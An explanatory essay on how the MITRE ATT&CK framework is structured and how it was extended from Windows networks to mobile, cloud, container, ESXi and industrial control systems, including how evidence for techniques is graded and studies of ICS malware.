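# Extending MITRE ATT&amp;CK to industrial control systems, mobile devices and cloud services

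## How the framework is built and where it was extended

MITRE ATT&CK, which stands for "Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge", is a free public catalogue of how attackers break into computer systems and what they do once inside. MITRE, a not-for-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, built the first version in 2013 for networks of Windows office computers. MITRE later extended the catalogue to cloud services, mobile phones and the control systems that run power grids, refineries and water plants. Security teams use it to describe incidents in shared terms and to check which known attacker behaviours their monitoring would miss.

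The design paper *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, revised March 2020) divides the catalogue into three technology domains. A domain is the ecosystem in which an attacker operates, with constraints that the attacker must get round or can exploit. Enterprise covers office networks and cloud services, Mobile covers phones and tablets, and ICS covers industrial control systems, the computers and devices that run a physical process. Each domain has its own matrix, a table with the attacker's goals as column headings and the ways of reaching them underneath.

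### One entry, from goal to observed attack

MITRE's worked example concerns passwords stolen from a Windows computer. It starts with a tactic, at the top of a column in the ATT&CK matrix. A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal and the reason for an action. Here the tactic is Credential Access, meaning the attacker wants account names, passwords or other secrets that give access to systems.

A technique is a way of reaching the goal. One technique under Credential Access, T1003, is to copy login credentials from where an operating system stores them. According to MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2017), the attacker usually gets either a readable password or a hash, a scrambled form of it. The technique works on Windows, Linux and macOS.

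A sub-technique sits one level below a technique and describes a more specific form of the same behaviour. MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2020) is the entry for LSASS Memory, T1003.001, which exists only on Windows. LSASS, the component that handles Windows logons, holds credentials in memory after someone signs in. An attacker with administrator rights can read these credentials and use them to reach other machines. Reaching other machines is a different goal, so it belongs to a different tactic, Lateral Movement.

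The last element is the procedure example, a documented case of someone using the technique. MITRE records that APT28, a group that US and British agencies identify with Russian military intelligence, regularly used its own tools and Mimikatz, a public password-extraction tool, and that it also copied the memory of LSASS.

Procedures and sub-techniques are easy to confuse because both are specific. Strom and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which APT28 uses PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool, to insert code into the LSASS process and read credentials from it. That is one procedure, but it involves three entries in the catalogue: PowerShell, Process Injection and LSASS Memory. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, sub-techniques are used to classify behaviour, while procedures are used to describe what somebody did in a real attack.

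Strom and colleagues also say that analysts should attach an example to the sub-technique if the report is specific enough and to the parent technique if it is vague, but never to both. This rule is not always followed, as the sentence about APT28's public and custom tools appears word for word in both entries.

The LSASS Memory entry has nearly eighty procedure examples. Most come from espionage or crime on office networks, but attackers also used this Windows technique on their way to industrial equipment, as in Sandworm Team's 2016 attack on the Ukrainian power grid and the Triton attack on the safety controllers of a petrochemical company.

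### The records around a technique

Several other kinds of record connect to techniques, including groups and software. A group is a cluster of activity that analysts track under a common name. MITRE cautions that organisations define the same group differently and may disagree about what it did. Software is any code that attackers use. Strom and colleagues divide it into malware, which is written for malicious purposes, and tools, which defenders and administrators may also use. Tools include Mimikatz and some utilities that come with Windows.

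A campaign is a set of intrusions over a specific period with common targets and objectives. The 2020 design paper included campaigns in its definition of a group, but MITRE now records them separately. A separate record is useful when several groups took part, or when nobody knows who was responsible, since the entry can refer to "threat actors". It also lets the catalogue include a single event such as the Maroochy Water Breach of 2000, in which an attacker used stolen engineering equipment and an Australian local government's wastewater controls to release 800,000 litres of raw sewage.

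Mitigations are classes of protection that can stop a technique from working, and MITRE describes them without recommending products. Those for LSASS Memory include the Windows feature Credential Guard, which, according to the entry, does not protect against every form of credential dumping. Advice on detecting an attack is kept in separate records, which have taken the form of "detection strategies" since version 18, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The strategy for LSASS Memory is to look for an unusual process that opens LSASS with full access and then writes out what it read.

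A platform is the system within a domain on which a technique works, such as Windows, Android or rented cloud infrastructure. The ICS domain also needed a type of record for assets. According to MITRE's *Assets*, a platform is generally an operating system or application, whereas an asset is a device, including its hardware, its place in the plant and its intended function. MITRE at first listed these devices as platforms and later separated them.

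The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gives the size of each domain in version 20, the current release:

| | Enterprise | Mobile | ICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Techniques | 227 | 78 | 78 |
| Sub-techniques | 479 | 47 | 26 |
| Groups | 178 | 20 | 14 |
| Software | 842 | 128 | 25 |
| Campaigns | 57 | 3 | 10 |
| Mitigations | 44 | 13 | 53 |
| Assets | – | – | 18 |

The whole ICS domain is based on 49 named groups, pieces of software and campaigns, fewer than the number of examples for the single Windows sub-technique described above. ICS has about a third as many techniques as Enterprise but more mitigations, so it is short of reported attacks rather than ideas about protection.

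Groups overlap across the domains more than software does. Enterprise includes 178 of the catalogue's 182 groups, and MITRE records the other four only in the other two domains. Of the 971 pieces of software, 129 do not appear in Enterprise. Largely the same attackers operate across the domains, but they usually need different code for a phone or an industrial plant.

### Three design principles

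Strom and colleagues name three ideas behind ATT&CK. The first is to take the attacker's perspective. ATT&CK describes actions by what the attacker is trying to achieve, so a defender can ask what could happen as well as what did. Many other security models start from what a defender wants to protect, or score how severe a software flaw is. An analyst using them often receives an alert with little idea of what caused it or what might come next.

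The same act can therefore belong in different columns. In the 2020 matrix, deleting files to avoid being noticed came under the tactic Defense Evasion, while deleting files to deprive the owner of them was Data Destruction, a technique under the tactic Impact.

The second principle is that entries should follow observed use. The main source is public reports of real incidents, which keeps out attacks that are theoretically possible but too difficult or too useless for anyone to bother with. MITRE also accepts some published research that isn't tied to a known attack, under rules that matter much more where public incidents are few. Because the matrix relies mainly on public reports, an empty space in it is weak evidence of safety. MITRE's *Get Started* advises looking beyond the matrix, since attackers may be doing things that nobody has documented.

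The third concerns the level of detail. Life-cycle models such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain are more abstract than ATT&CK. The Kill Chain describes an attack as a series of ordered phases, whereas ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order and an intrusion may skip some of them. Life-cycle models explain the general course of an intrusion well, but they don't identify which action on which machine would leave a trace. Exploit databases are more detailed than ATT&CK. They document particular flaws, often with working code, but contain little about when or why an attacker would use an exploit. Strom and colleagues aim for a level between the two, where a description of an attacker's action is concrete enough to connect with a defence.

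Whether an attack gets its own technique depends less on how common or famous it is than on whether a separate entry would help a defender. Process Injection, in which an attacker hides code inside a legitimate running program, has its own entry because its core behaviour is distinct from that of neighbouring techniques and many groups use it. SQL injection, in which an attacker submits database commands through a badly built web page, is common and has many variants, but defenders detect and prevent them in much the same way, so it is included in a broader technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application.

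Each principle becomes harder to follow outside Windows. Attackers may want something different from a water plant than from a file server, and fewer of their attacks are publicly reported. Defenders may have different logs or none.

### From Windows to phones, clouds and plants

ATT&CK began as a tool for an experiment. In 2010 MITRE set up the Fort Meade Experiment (FMX), which gave researchers a live section of the company's corporate network to monitor. One team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them, assuming the intruder was already inside. They judged success mainly by asking, "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" To answer this, both teams needed the same list of behaviours.

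MITRE created the first model in September 2013 and released it publicly in May 2015, with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. In 2017 it added macOS and Linux, and the expanded catalogue became ATT&CK for Enterprise. That year MITRE also released ATT&CK for Mobile and PRE-ATT&CK, a companion catalogue of what attackers do before they break in. Enterprise had grown to 219 techniques by April 2018, according to the first edition of Strom and colleagues' paper, which still lists only two domains.

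Cloud followed in 2019 as a set of new platforms inside Enterprise. MITRE first named many of them after products, including Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure AD and Office 365. That proved a poor fit, and version 16 removed Azure AD, Office 365 and Google Workspace, as MITRE's *Updates* (2024) describe. The current cloud platforms are all generic: IaaS, SaaS, Office Suite and Identity Provider (a service that checks sign-ins for many applications).

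MITRE released ATT&CK for ICS as a separate domain on 7 January 2020. According to MITRE (2020), more than 100 people from 39 organisations, including industrial security firms, equipment manufacturers, national laboratories and universities, had reviewed or contributed to it before launch. MITRE acknowledged at the time that parts of the Enterprise catalogue also applied to industrial systems, often to how attackers get in. The new domain added what attackers do once they reach the specialised applications and protocols that control physical equipment.

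The original catalogue, Enterprise, kept changing while MITRE extended the framework. It gained the Impact tactic in 2019, for attacks that damage or disrupt rather than steal, and sub-techniques in 2020. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes a release that split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. At least one improvement to Enterprise came from an extension. Mobile was the first domain to keep mitigations as separate, linked records, and MITRE copied the arrangement to Enterprise in July 2019.

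### The equipment in a plant

An industrial control system connects software to machinery. In a water plant, a sensor might measure the level in a tank and send the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. The PLC runs a program written for that plant, which starts a pump when the level drops too far. The PLC's operating mode determines whether it runs its program and whether an engineer can load a new one, so an attacker has an obvious reason to change the mode.

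Operators supervise the process through a screen called a human-machine interface (HMI), where they can read the tank level and change settings. The HMI may be a panel fixed to the machine or ordinary software on a Windows computer. Operators usually have no other quick way to see the process, so an attacker who falsifies the display can hide a dangerous condition from the people able to correct it.

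A safety instrumented system is a separate layer of protection with its own controllers. It shuts the process down when, for example, pressure passes a dangerous limit, whatever the ordinary PLC is doing. MITRE notes that safety controllers typically have redundant hardware and processors, so that one failed component does not disable them. Tampering with a safety controller may have no visible effect until the plant needs it. In the Triton case, the victim discovered the tampering because a fault in the malware tripped the safety system.

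Few plants are isolated from the corporate network. A data historian, the server that stores readings and alarms over time, commonly needs a connection to it because business analysts use the data. An attacker who starts with a stolen Windows password could use such a connection to move towards the machinery.

### Phones and cloud accounts

Phones are more closed than office computers. Android and iOS put each app in a sandbox, a walled-off area with its own storage, and the operating system controls whether the app can use the microphone, location or contacts. Malicious software on a phone therefore has to get the owner to grant it permissions, abuse a feature that already has them, or exploit a flaw to escape the sandbox. Security software is subject to the same restrictions and can monitor much less than it could on Windows.

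A phone also depends on a cellular network, the radio masts and switching equipment that carry its calls, texts and mobile data. A telephone company runs this network, and neither the phone's owner nor the owner's employer can inspect it. Strom and colleagues single out the network as a reason Mobile had to differ from Enterprise, because an attacker can intercept a phone's connection to it or force the phone to use a less secure connection.

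A cloud account is an identity that a provider recognises, belonging to a person or a program, with a set of permissions attached. Anyone who controls an account with broad permissions can copy data and create or delete machines from anywhere in the world. After a successful sign-in, the provider issues an access token, which is data that proves to other services that the holder has already logged in. A thief with a valid token may need neither the password nor the code sent to the owner's phone. MITRE's *Credential Access* (2018), the entry for Mobile's own tactic of that name, also lists tokens among the attacker's targets on phones, alongside passwords and cryptographic keys.

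How much of the underlying system a customer can see depends on the kind of cloud service. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents virtual machines, storage and networks and runs an operating system on them. If that system is Windows, an intruder can try to read the memory of its LSASS process, just as on an office computer. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished application, such as online email, and the provider runs everything beneath it. The customer has no server memory to guard or monitor and has to look for intruders in whatever records of sign-ins and account activity the provider supplies.

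## Deciding whether a new environment needs its own matrix

When attackers move into a technology that ATT&CK does not cover, MITRE can add a new domain with its own tactics and techniques. It can also add a new platform to an existing domain, which keeps the domain's tactics and reuses any techniques that still apply. A third option is a separate model outside ATT&CK that borrows its method, such as ATLAS, MITRE's knowledge base of attacks on AI systems.

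The word "matrix" is ambiguous because a platform can have a matrix too. In a talk covered by TechTarget's *Mitre ATT&CK*, Forrester analyst Brian Kime described ATT&CK as a collection of matrices and said users can filter the Enterprise one by operating system or cloud platform. "ATT&CK for Containers" is a view of this kind, and its techniques belong to Enterprise even though it looks like a separate product.

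MITRE's choices so far have been mixed:

| Subject | First release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile devices | 2017 | Domain |
| Preparation before an attack (PRE-ATT&CK) | 2017 | Separate model, merged into Enterprise in 2020 |
| Cloud services | 2019 | Enterprise platforms |
| Industrial control systems | January 2020 | Domain |
| Routers and switches | October 2020 | Enterprise platform |
| Containers | 2021 | Enterprise platform |
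| ESXi hypervisor | 2025 | Enterprise platform |

### Domain or platform

Strom and colleagues define a domain by the constraints it puts on an attacker. That definition alone is too loose to determine whether an environment needs its own matrix. For example, macOS and Windows constrain an attacker differently, but MITRE keeps both in the Enterprise matrix.

Comparing tactics helps in deciding whether a new environment needs its own matrix. Windows, macOS and Linux share one set of tactics because attackers want much the same things from all three. Tactics differ where the attacker's goals and the technology differ. Mobile is one example, because of attacks on a phone's network connection. ICS is at least as clear a case, since an attacker there may want to stop a pump or keep a safety system from acting.

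A new adversary goal does not always require a new domain. MITRE added the Impact tactic to the existing Enterprise matrix, and had earlier split Collection from Exfiltration there because gathering data and removing it from the network happen at different times and leave traces in different places. Adding a column is a small change if the rest of the matrix still fits. In practice, the decision seems to depend on how much of the existing catalogue would remain useful in the new environment.

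The main argument for treating a new environment as a platform within an existing domain is that the two share techniques. If most techniques carry over, creating a new domain means writing the same entries again and then updating every copy. Strom and colleagues faced a similar problem on a smaller scale when they designed sub-techniques. Dividing the technique Valid Accounts by operating system would have produced the same three sub-techniques (local, domain and default accounts) for Windows, macOS and Linux, so they didn't divide it that way.

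Adding an environment as a platform in an existing matrix also keeps an intrusion in one matrix when the attacker moves between technologies. Sekhar Sarukkai, who ran McAfee's cloud business, told TechTarget that attackers commonly infect an administrator's computer and then use the administrator's account to attack the company's cloud services, while some move from the cloud to the computer. Separate domains would split such an attack across two matrices at its most important step, the move between the computer and the cloud.

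One reason to create a separate domain is to spare users techniques they don't need. An engineer at a water plant, for example, has little use for most Enterprise techniques. In 2020, when Enterprise had 156 techniques, Adam Pennington of MITRE said that users' biggest difficulty was being overwhelmed. Every platform added to Enterprise makes that worse, although filtering helps.

Having separate teams of defenders is a weaker reason for a separate matrix than it first appears. A survey by McAfee and the University of California, Berkeley found that only 39% of enterprises correlated events from their cloud services, networks and individual computers when they investigated threats. Attackers benefit from those divisions, and matrices divided the same way would not help defenders notice an attack that crosses from one environment to another.

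Nor does it help much to ask who the attackers are, since they are largely the same in every domain.

### What went wrong with PRE-ATT&CK

PRE-ATT&CK, the catalogue of preparations such as choosing and researching a target, was large, with 15 tactics and 148 techniques according to CyCognito's *MITRE ATT&CK*. Keeping it separate was sensible because, as Strom and colleagues describe it, it was independent of technology. An attacker might research a company's staff in the same way before attacking its laptops, phones or machinery.

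PRE-ATT&CK and Enterprise were hard to separate at the point where preparation turns into intrusion. PRE-ATT&CK included techniques for launching an attack and compromising the target, which is also where Enterprise begins. In April 2018 MITRE added a tactic called Initial Access and several Execution techniques to Enterprise to cover these steps. It had to rework the material because PRE-ATT&CK described attacks at a different level of detail from Enterprise.

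After that, PRE-ATT&CK received little attention. The March 2020 release reorganised Enterprise around sub-techniques, but for PRE-ATT&CK MITRE lists only two removals and no new or revised techniques. According to MITRE's *Archived changelog*, the separate model ended on 27 October 2020, when MITRE moved its content into two new Enterprise tactics, Reconnaissance (research on the target) and Resource Development (acquiring things such as servers, certificates and software).

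In August 2026, before version 20, MITRE's *PRE Matrix* had 21 techniques, 12 under Reconnaissance and 9 under Resource Development, compared with 148 in the old model. MITRE discarded less of the old model than this drop suggests, because it had already moved part of it into Initial Access and sub-techniques now hold some of the detail.

The merger left some oddities. MITRE classes PRE as a platform, although it is a label for activity outside the victim's environment rather than a system on which anything runs. Strom and colleagues also said the subject spanned several domains, but it now belongs to only one. Even so, I expect few users to want the old arrangement back, because an analyst can now follow an intruder from research to theft in one matrix.

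### Platforms that were too narrow

MITRE made a smaller mistake with the cloud. In October 2019 it added or updated 36 techniques for cloud services and divided them among six platforms. Three were infrastructure rented from different companies: Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud Platform. The others were SaaS, Office 365 and Azure AD, Microsoft's service for managing accounts and sign-ins.

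After eighteen months, MITRE replaced the three infrastructure platforms with a single IaaS platform in version 9 (MITRE, 2021). The same release added Google Workspace, Google's set of office applications. In *ATT&CK v9 Introduces Containers, Google Workspace*, Kovacs quotes MITRE as explaining that ATT&CK already covered Office 365 and Google's customers should be able to record similar behaviour.

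That was fair to Google's customers, but it implied that every competing product should get its own platform, even though many of the techniques would be the same. In version 16, MITRE replaced the remaining product names with general categories to reflect attackers' activity better. This correction was probably easier than the one for PRE-ATT&CK, because the techniques were already in the right domain.

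Sometimes a platform needs only a better name. In 2020 MITRE called its platform for routers and switches "Network", a name that readers could take to cover any network activity. In 2025 it renamed the platform "Network Devices" to make the scope clearer.

There is no example yet of the opposite error, in which MITRE adds a platform and later has to turn it into a domain. Mobile and ICS were both domains from the start. The signs of this error would probably be techniques that fit no column, or columns that mean something different on one platform than on the others.

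### ESXi

MITRE had removed product names from the cloud platforms, but in April 2025 it added a platform named after a product, ESXi. ESXi is VMware's hypervisor, software that runs many virtual machines on one physical server. An attacker who controls the hypervisor can affect all of those machines at once.

ESXi was easy to classify as a platform within an existing domain. According to Help Net Security's *Released*, MITRE adapted 34 existing techniques to it and wrote only 4 new ones, so about nine in ten techniques in a separate ESXi domain would have been duplicates.

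The name was a harder decision. Amy Robertson of MITRE told *Help Net Security* that the team had considered a broader platform covering all hypervisors that run directly on hardware, but that reports of real attacks were "heavily focused on ESXi". Attackers had used ESXi especially for ransomware and to keep long-term access. According to the publication's summary of an interview about the release, Pennington added that many organisations did not monitor these systems closely.

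MITRE also limited the platform mainly to the hypervisor's own operating system. The platform includes the management server, vCenter, only when an attacker's actions there directly affect ESXi, such as using vCenter to take over the hypervisor.

A product name makes sense because a general platform would have implied that MITRE knew about attacks on products for which there was little reporting. The name may not last, because if attackers turn to other hypervisors, MITRE will face the same choice it faced with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Robertson said that MITRE would work with the community to include those behaviours.

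### Container orchestration

A container packages an application with the files it needs. Several containers can run on one machine, separated from each other but sharing its operating system. Orchestration software, most famously Kubernetes, starts, stops and replaces containers across many machines.

Users had often asked MITRE whether ATT&CK would cover containers, and Microsoft had already published its own matrix of threats to Kubernetes. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that works with member companies, investigated the question with sponsorship from Microsoft, Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase. Ante and Bajzek (2021) explain in *The evolution of a matrix* that the team would write new ATT&CK content if there was enough public evidence, and would otherwise publish a report on what attackers were known to be doing.

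The team soon decided that there was more than enough, but Kovacs reports that there had been a debate over whether containers belonged in ATT&CK. The vast majority of known attacks led to cryptomining, in which an intruder uses somebody else's computers to earn cryptocurrency, and ATT&CK already had a technique for that, Resource Hijacking. The developers answered that attackers had also used containers to collect and steal data, and that such incidents were under-reported.

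An attack with a familiar ending can still have unfamiliar steps. This is a better argument than under-reporting, which is hard to check from outside. Microsoft observed six techniques from its matrix in one cryptomining campaign against Kubernetes. Besides mining, the attackers came in through exposed interfaces, created new containers, gave them names like those of legitimate ones, listed stored secrets and used the interface that controls Kubernetes. A defender could have noticed any of these.

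The team first compared each technique in Microsoft's matrix with reports of real attacks. Where the evidence was sufficient, it checked whether an Enterprise technique already covered the behaviour, and it preferred an existing entry to a new one. Ante and Bajzek give examples of the results, including these:

| What the attacker does | Microsoft's entry | ATT&CK's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits a flaw in an exposed application | Application vulnerability | Exploit Public-Facing Application |
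| Enters through an exposed management interface | Exposed sensitive interfaces | External Remote Services |
| Deletes logs | Clear container logs | Indicator Removal on Host |
| Gives a malicious container a familiar name | Pod/container name similarity | Masquerading: Match Legitimate Name or Location |
| Starts a new container | New container | Deploy Container |
| Runs commands in an existing container | Exec into container; bash/cmd inside container | Container Administration Command |
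| Schedules a container to run | Kubernetes CronJob | Scheduled Task/Job: Container Orchestration Job |
| Reaches the machine underneath | HostPath mount; writable volume mounts on the host | Escape to Host |

The first four rows went into general Enterprise techniques. The last four needed entries specific to containers, though the scheduled job became a sub-technique of an existing Enterprise technique. In two of these rows, the team also merged a pair of Microsoft's entries into one.

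ATT&CK left out some of the techniques in Microsoft's matrix because nobody had seen them used in an attack. One was CoreDNS poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the service that Kubernetes uses to find each application's address. Microsoft had included it because its researchers knew it was possible.

Lateral movement needed a different solution. Microsoft had listed several forms of it, some of which took the attacker out of the containers. The Center treated these as moves from one ATT&CK platform to another, such as from Containers to the cloud.

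According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *ATT&CK for Containers*, the team used a single platform to cover both Kubernetes, which manages whole collections of containers, and software such as Docker, which runs individual ones. Splitting them would have created the kind of division that MITRE was removing from the cloud in the same release. Unlike PRE-ATT&CK, the platform has kept growing, and SecurityWeek (2025) lists Kubernetes among the subjects of new Enterprise techniques in version 18.

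### Influence operations

Strom and colleagues name two cases in which applying ATT&CK's method can produce a useful model that is not an ATT&CK model. The first is a subject with little or no information about real attackers. The second is a subject outside computer networks, however good the information is.

Their example of the second is AMITT (Adversarial Misinformation and Influence Tactics and Techniques), a Credibility Coalition project that describes misinformation and influence campaigns. Its builders could follow ATT&CK's rule about evidence because influence campaigns take place in public, where people can document them. They could also divide a campaign into goals and methods, as ATT&CK does with an intrusion.

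A campaign that spreads a false story through social media has a different target from the intrusions that the Enterprise matrix covers, and it may never break into anything. The campaigners can use accounts they opened themselves, on a platform that is working as its owner intended. Most of Enterprise's techniques for stealing passwords or moving between machines would be irrelevant, as would most of the logs that a network defender collects.

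PRE-ATT&CK also described activity that was not tied to any one technology. It was suitable for Enterprise because the research and preparation it described led to an intrusion, usually by the same attacker against the same victim. An influence campaign, however, can be complete without an intrusion. If a campaign does include one, for instance to steal emails and publish them, ATT&CK can describe the theft and a model like AMITT can describe what the campaigners do with the emails.

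### Building automation

Building automation systems control heating, ventilation, lifts and the like. They are computer systems with sensors and controllers, so unlike influence campaigns, they fall within ATT&CK's subject. Strom and colleagues tentatively give them as an example of the other reason for exclusion, which is too little information about attackers.

A gap in public reports of attacks may exist because nobody collects and reports the data, or because there are no attackers. The two cases look the same in a catalogue of those reports, but they have very different implications for the owner of a building.

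Somebody could still build a matrix for these systems, but much of it would have to come from theory or from red teams, the specialists whom organisations hire to attack their own systems. It could help an engineer who wants to know what is possible, but it would be less useful for deciding which attacks to prepare for first, which is a large part of what people use ATT&CK for. MITRE also removes entries of this kind from ATT&CK. In March 2020 it deprecated two Enterprise techniques, Shared Webroot and Source, because they were little used in real attacks.

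Even if good reports of attacks on buildings accumulated, a new domain would probably be the wrong choice. An attacker who shuts down a ventilation system is interfering with a physical process, which the ICS domain already covers, and ICS has asset records for different kinds of equipment. MITRE could add new assets and examples there first, and consider a separate domain only if attackers turned out to have goals in buildings that the ICS tactics didn't cover.

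Strom and colleagues set no minimum number of reports for a new matrix. Containers qualified even though most of the reported activity was cryptomining, and the ICS domain is still based on few reported attacks.

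## Deciding what counts as evidence when few attacks are public

MITRE's rule that entries should be based on observed use is easiest to apply to Windows, because security companies regularly publish detailed reports of Windows intrusions. Where few attacks are public, applying the rule strictly would leave much of a new matrix blank until enough victims came forward. If MITRE relaxed the rule, the matrix would fill with attacks that researchers find plausible, and defenders could no longer assume that anyone carries them out.

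### Four grades of evidence

Strom and colleagues sort the evidence that attackers use a technique into four grades:

| Grade | What sources show | What MITRE considers before adding an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | Public sources describe use in real attacks | Only the usual tests, such as whether the technique is distinct |
| Reported, non-public | Private sources describe use, and public sources show that the technique exists | The same tests |
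| Underreported | Attackers are probably using the technique, but there are no proper reports | How credible the source is |
| Unreported | No source, public or private, describes use | How useful the technique would be and how likely attackers are to adopt it |

MITRE can't rely on public reports alone because, according to Strom and colleagues, the vast majority of incidents that defenders discover never become public. A company can often describe an intruder's method without revealing anything sensitive about itself. MITRE accepts such accounts, even circumstantial ones, as evidence that attackers have used a technique.

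The unreported grade, the most permissive, covers new methods that researchers or red teams have published but that nobody has connected to a real attacker. In its FAQ, MITRE defends using such research by arguing that attackers often adopt new methods quickly. Strom and colleagues leave the decision to MITRE's discretion, so similar cases can turn out differently. The team that wrote the container techniques left out CoreDNS poisoning because nobody had seen it in an attack, although the unreported grade would have allowed it.

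Evidence was also scarce for parts of Enterprise. Strom and colleagues note that there were fewer reports of persistent, organised groups attacking Linux and macOS than Windows. For Linux and macOS, MITRE could use reports of attacks by anyone, provided the technique resembled what persistent groups usually do.

MITRE uses the grades to decide what to include but does not show them on the entries. Readers can see only whether a technique has procedure examples. A technique without examples may be a researcher's idea that no attacker has tried, or something that several companies have seen but won't discuss in public.

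### The records behind each domain

Dividing the version 20 totals from MITRE by the number of techniques gives a rough idea of how much material supports each domain:

| | Enterprise | Mobile | ICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 227 | 78 | 78 |
| Software | 842 | 128 | 25 |
| Campaigns | 57 | 3 | 10 |
| Software per technique | 3.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Software per technique or sub-technique | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
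| Campaigns per technique | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

Enterprise has more than ten times as much software per technique as ICS. Most ICS techniques can still have an example, because one piece of malware usually uses several techniques. In *An Evidence-Driven Analysis of Threat Information Sharing Challenges for Industrial Control Systems*, Hahn, Krief and colleagues (2025) counted 196 procedure examples from 22 malware families in an earlier version of the ICS domain, or about nine per family. The 79 techniques in their data average 2.5 examples each, while in Enterprise, LSASS Memory alone has nearly eighty.

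The ratio also depends on how finely MITRE divides attackers' behaviour. If sub-techniques count as well, most of the difference between Enterprise and Mobile disappears, but ICS remains far behind.

A count of software misses attacks that need no special malware. *Understanding ICS Malware* (Wylie, 2025), a paper from the industrial security company Dragos, states that ICS malware is only a small subset of ICS threats. The Maroochy attacker, for example, used stolen engineering equipment to release the sewage.

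Ranking the domains by number of campaigns gives a different order, with ICS ahead of Mobile. This is probably because an analyst can take apart a malicious phone app without knowing who its victims were, while an attack on a plant tends to become public as an event.

The domains' records also overlap. Enterprise includes 57 of the catalogue's 61 campaigns, so only four are listed under Mobile or ICS but not Enterprise. At least six of the ten ICS campaigns must therefore also appear in Enterprise.

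These totals don't include a separate figure for the cloud, because MITRE counts cloud attacks together with those on Windows and the other Enterprise platforms. Counting software would be a poor way to measure cloud attacks anyway, because an intruder with a stolen account may not need any.

### How MITRE first filled the cloud platforms

MITRE brought forward its work on the cloud in 2019 because of "overwhelming demand". The work was difficult because few incidents were public, and almost all the ideas for techniques came from the community. MITRE described this as a first for a new technology domain, although cloud was part of the Enterprise domain rather than a separate one.

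The security company Tripwire mentioned two well-known cases when it covered the release. In 2014 an attacker gained access to the system that controlled accounts and permissions for Code Spaces, a company that hosted source code on Amazon's cloud. The attacker destroyed everything the company had there, and Code Spaces had to shut down. In 2019 a software engineer stole details of 106 million credit card applications that the bank Capital One kept in Amazon's cloud. Tripwire linked this theft to one of the new techniques, Data from Cloud Storage Object.

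Two cases, Code Spaces and Capital One, can support only a few of the 36 techniques that MITRE added or updated. Many of the others, including Valid Accounts and Brute Force, already existed in Enterprise, and MITRE only had to extend them. This needed little extra evidence, because attackers who guess passwords on office networks will very likely try it on cloud accounts too. The techniques that make sense only in a cloud are more doubtful. In one of these, Unused Cloud Regions, an intruder creates machines in a part of the world where the customer has none and so may not be looking. Neither case, as Tripwire describes them, is an example of this.

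The strength of the evidence also depends on who in the community contributed the idea. An investigator who had cleaned up after a cloud intrusion could supply reported, non-public evidence, while a researcher who had tried something in a test account could supply only an unreported technique. MITRE's release notes do not distinguish between the two, so knowing that contributors supplied the ideas does not show how many of the techniques attackers had used.

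### Studies of industrial malware

The public record of attacks on industrial systems is short. In *Threat-Based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Srinivasan and Karimi (2025) list what they call all major ICS incidents from 2000 to 2022. The list has 22 entries, a few of which combine several incidents. They class 12 as indirect, meaning that an attack on office systems disrupted production, and 10 as targeted at industrial equipment. The count of 10 may be too high, because it includes the 2019 ransomware attack on the aluminium company Norsk Hydro, which by their own account hit corporate servers and PCs.

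Researchers therefore have very small samples for working out which techniques are most common in ICS malware. In *Automating ICS Malware Analysis with MITRE ATT&CK*, Kurt, Saxena and colleagues (2025) compared five malware families: BlackEnergy, Industroyer, Industroyer2, Pipedream and Triton. They highlighted four techniques that each appeared in three of the five. Two are ways of finding and identifying other devices on the network. The others are Standard Application Layer Protocol, in which the attacker controls the malware through ordinary network protocols, and Unauthorized Command Message, in which the attacker sends instructions to industrial equipment.

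Sarai and Vlajic, in *Comparative Analysis of ICS Malware Using MITRE ATT&CK*, used a somewhat larger sample of 10 high-impact strains and analysed six strains of ransomware separately. Five techniques each appeared in at least four of the 10 high-impact strains. The ransomware used fewer and different techniques, and most of it caused a loss of productivity and revenue. The high-impact malware also caused more dangerous effects, such as loss of safety.

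For comparison, Oosthoek and Doerr mapped 951 families of Windows malware to ATT&CK, in a study described in *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2025).

With five families, each one that uses a technique adds 20 percentage points to that technique's share. If the five were a random sample of all ICS malware, including malware that nobody has found yet, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of a technique found in three of them would be about 15% to 95%. The real uncertainty is greater because the sample is not random and the families are not independent. Industroyer2 is a later version of Industroyer, so Unauthorized Command Message appears in two separate lines of malware rather than three.

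Both studies also took their data from MITRE's catalogue. If they agree on a technique, they may simply be counting the same records twice.

The way MITRE organizes those records can also affect the results. Kurt and colleagues list no Enterprise tactics for Triton, yet the attackers had to get through Windows computers to reach the safety controllers. Hahn and colleagues explain that ATT&CK lists the steps used to gain access to the plant under a group, TEMP.Veles, while the Triton software entry mostly covers what happened afterwards. A study that counts only software entries will miss the earlier part of the attack.

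There seems to be no published count of ICS techniques that lack a procedure example. Hahn and colleagues could have produced one from their data but report only the totals. The nearest figure comes from Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, which compares 22 industry sources and finds that 36% of ATT&CK's techniques and 85% of its sub-techniques appear in none of them. These figures cover a limited period, and MITRE may have older or less prominent examples for many of the same entries. Still, they show that large parts of the catalogue can go unmentioned even when many companies are reporting.

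### Whether "often recorded" means "often used"

Reports about office networks mostly mention a small share of ATT&CK's techniques. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024) found that 60 of 594 techniques accounted for 66.2% of all mentions in threat reports, and concluded that attackers rely on a small set of techniques. *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2022) found that 62% of the groups and malware it studied used Command and Scripting Interpreter, the most common technique.

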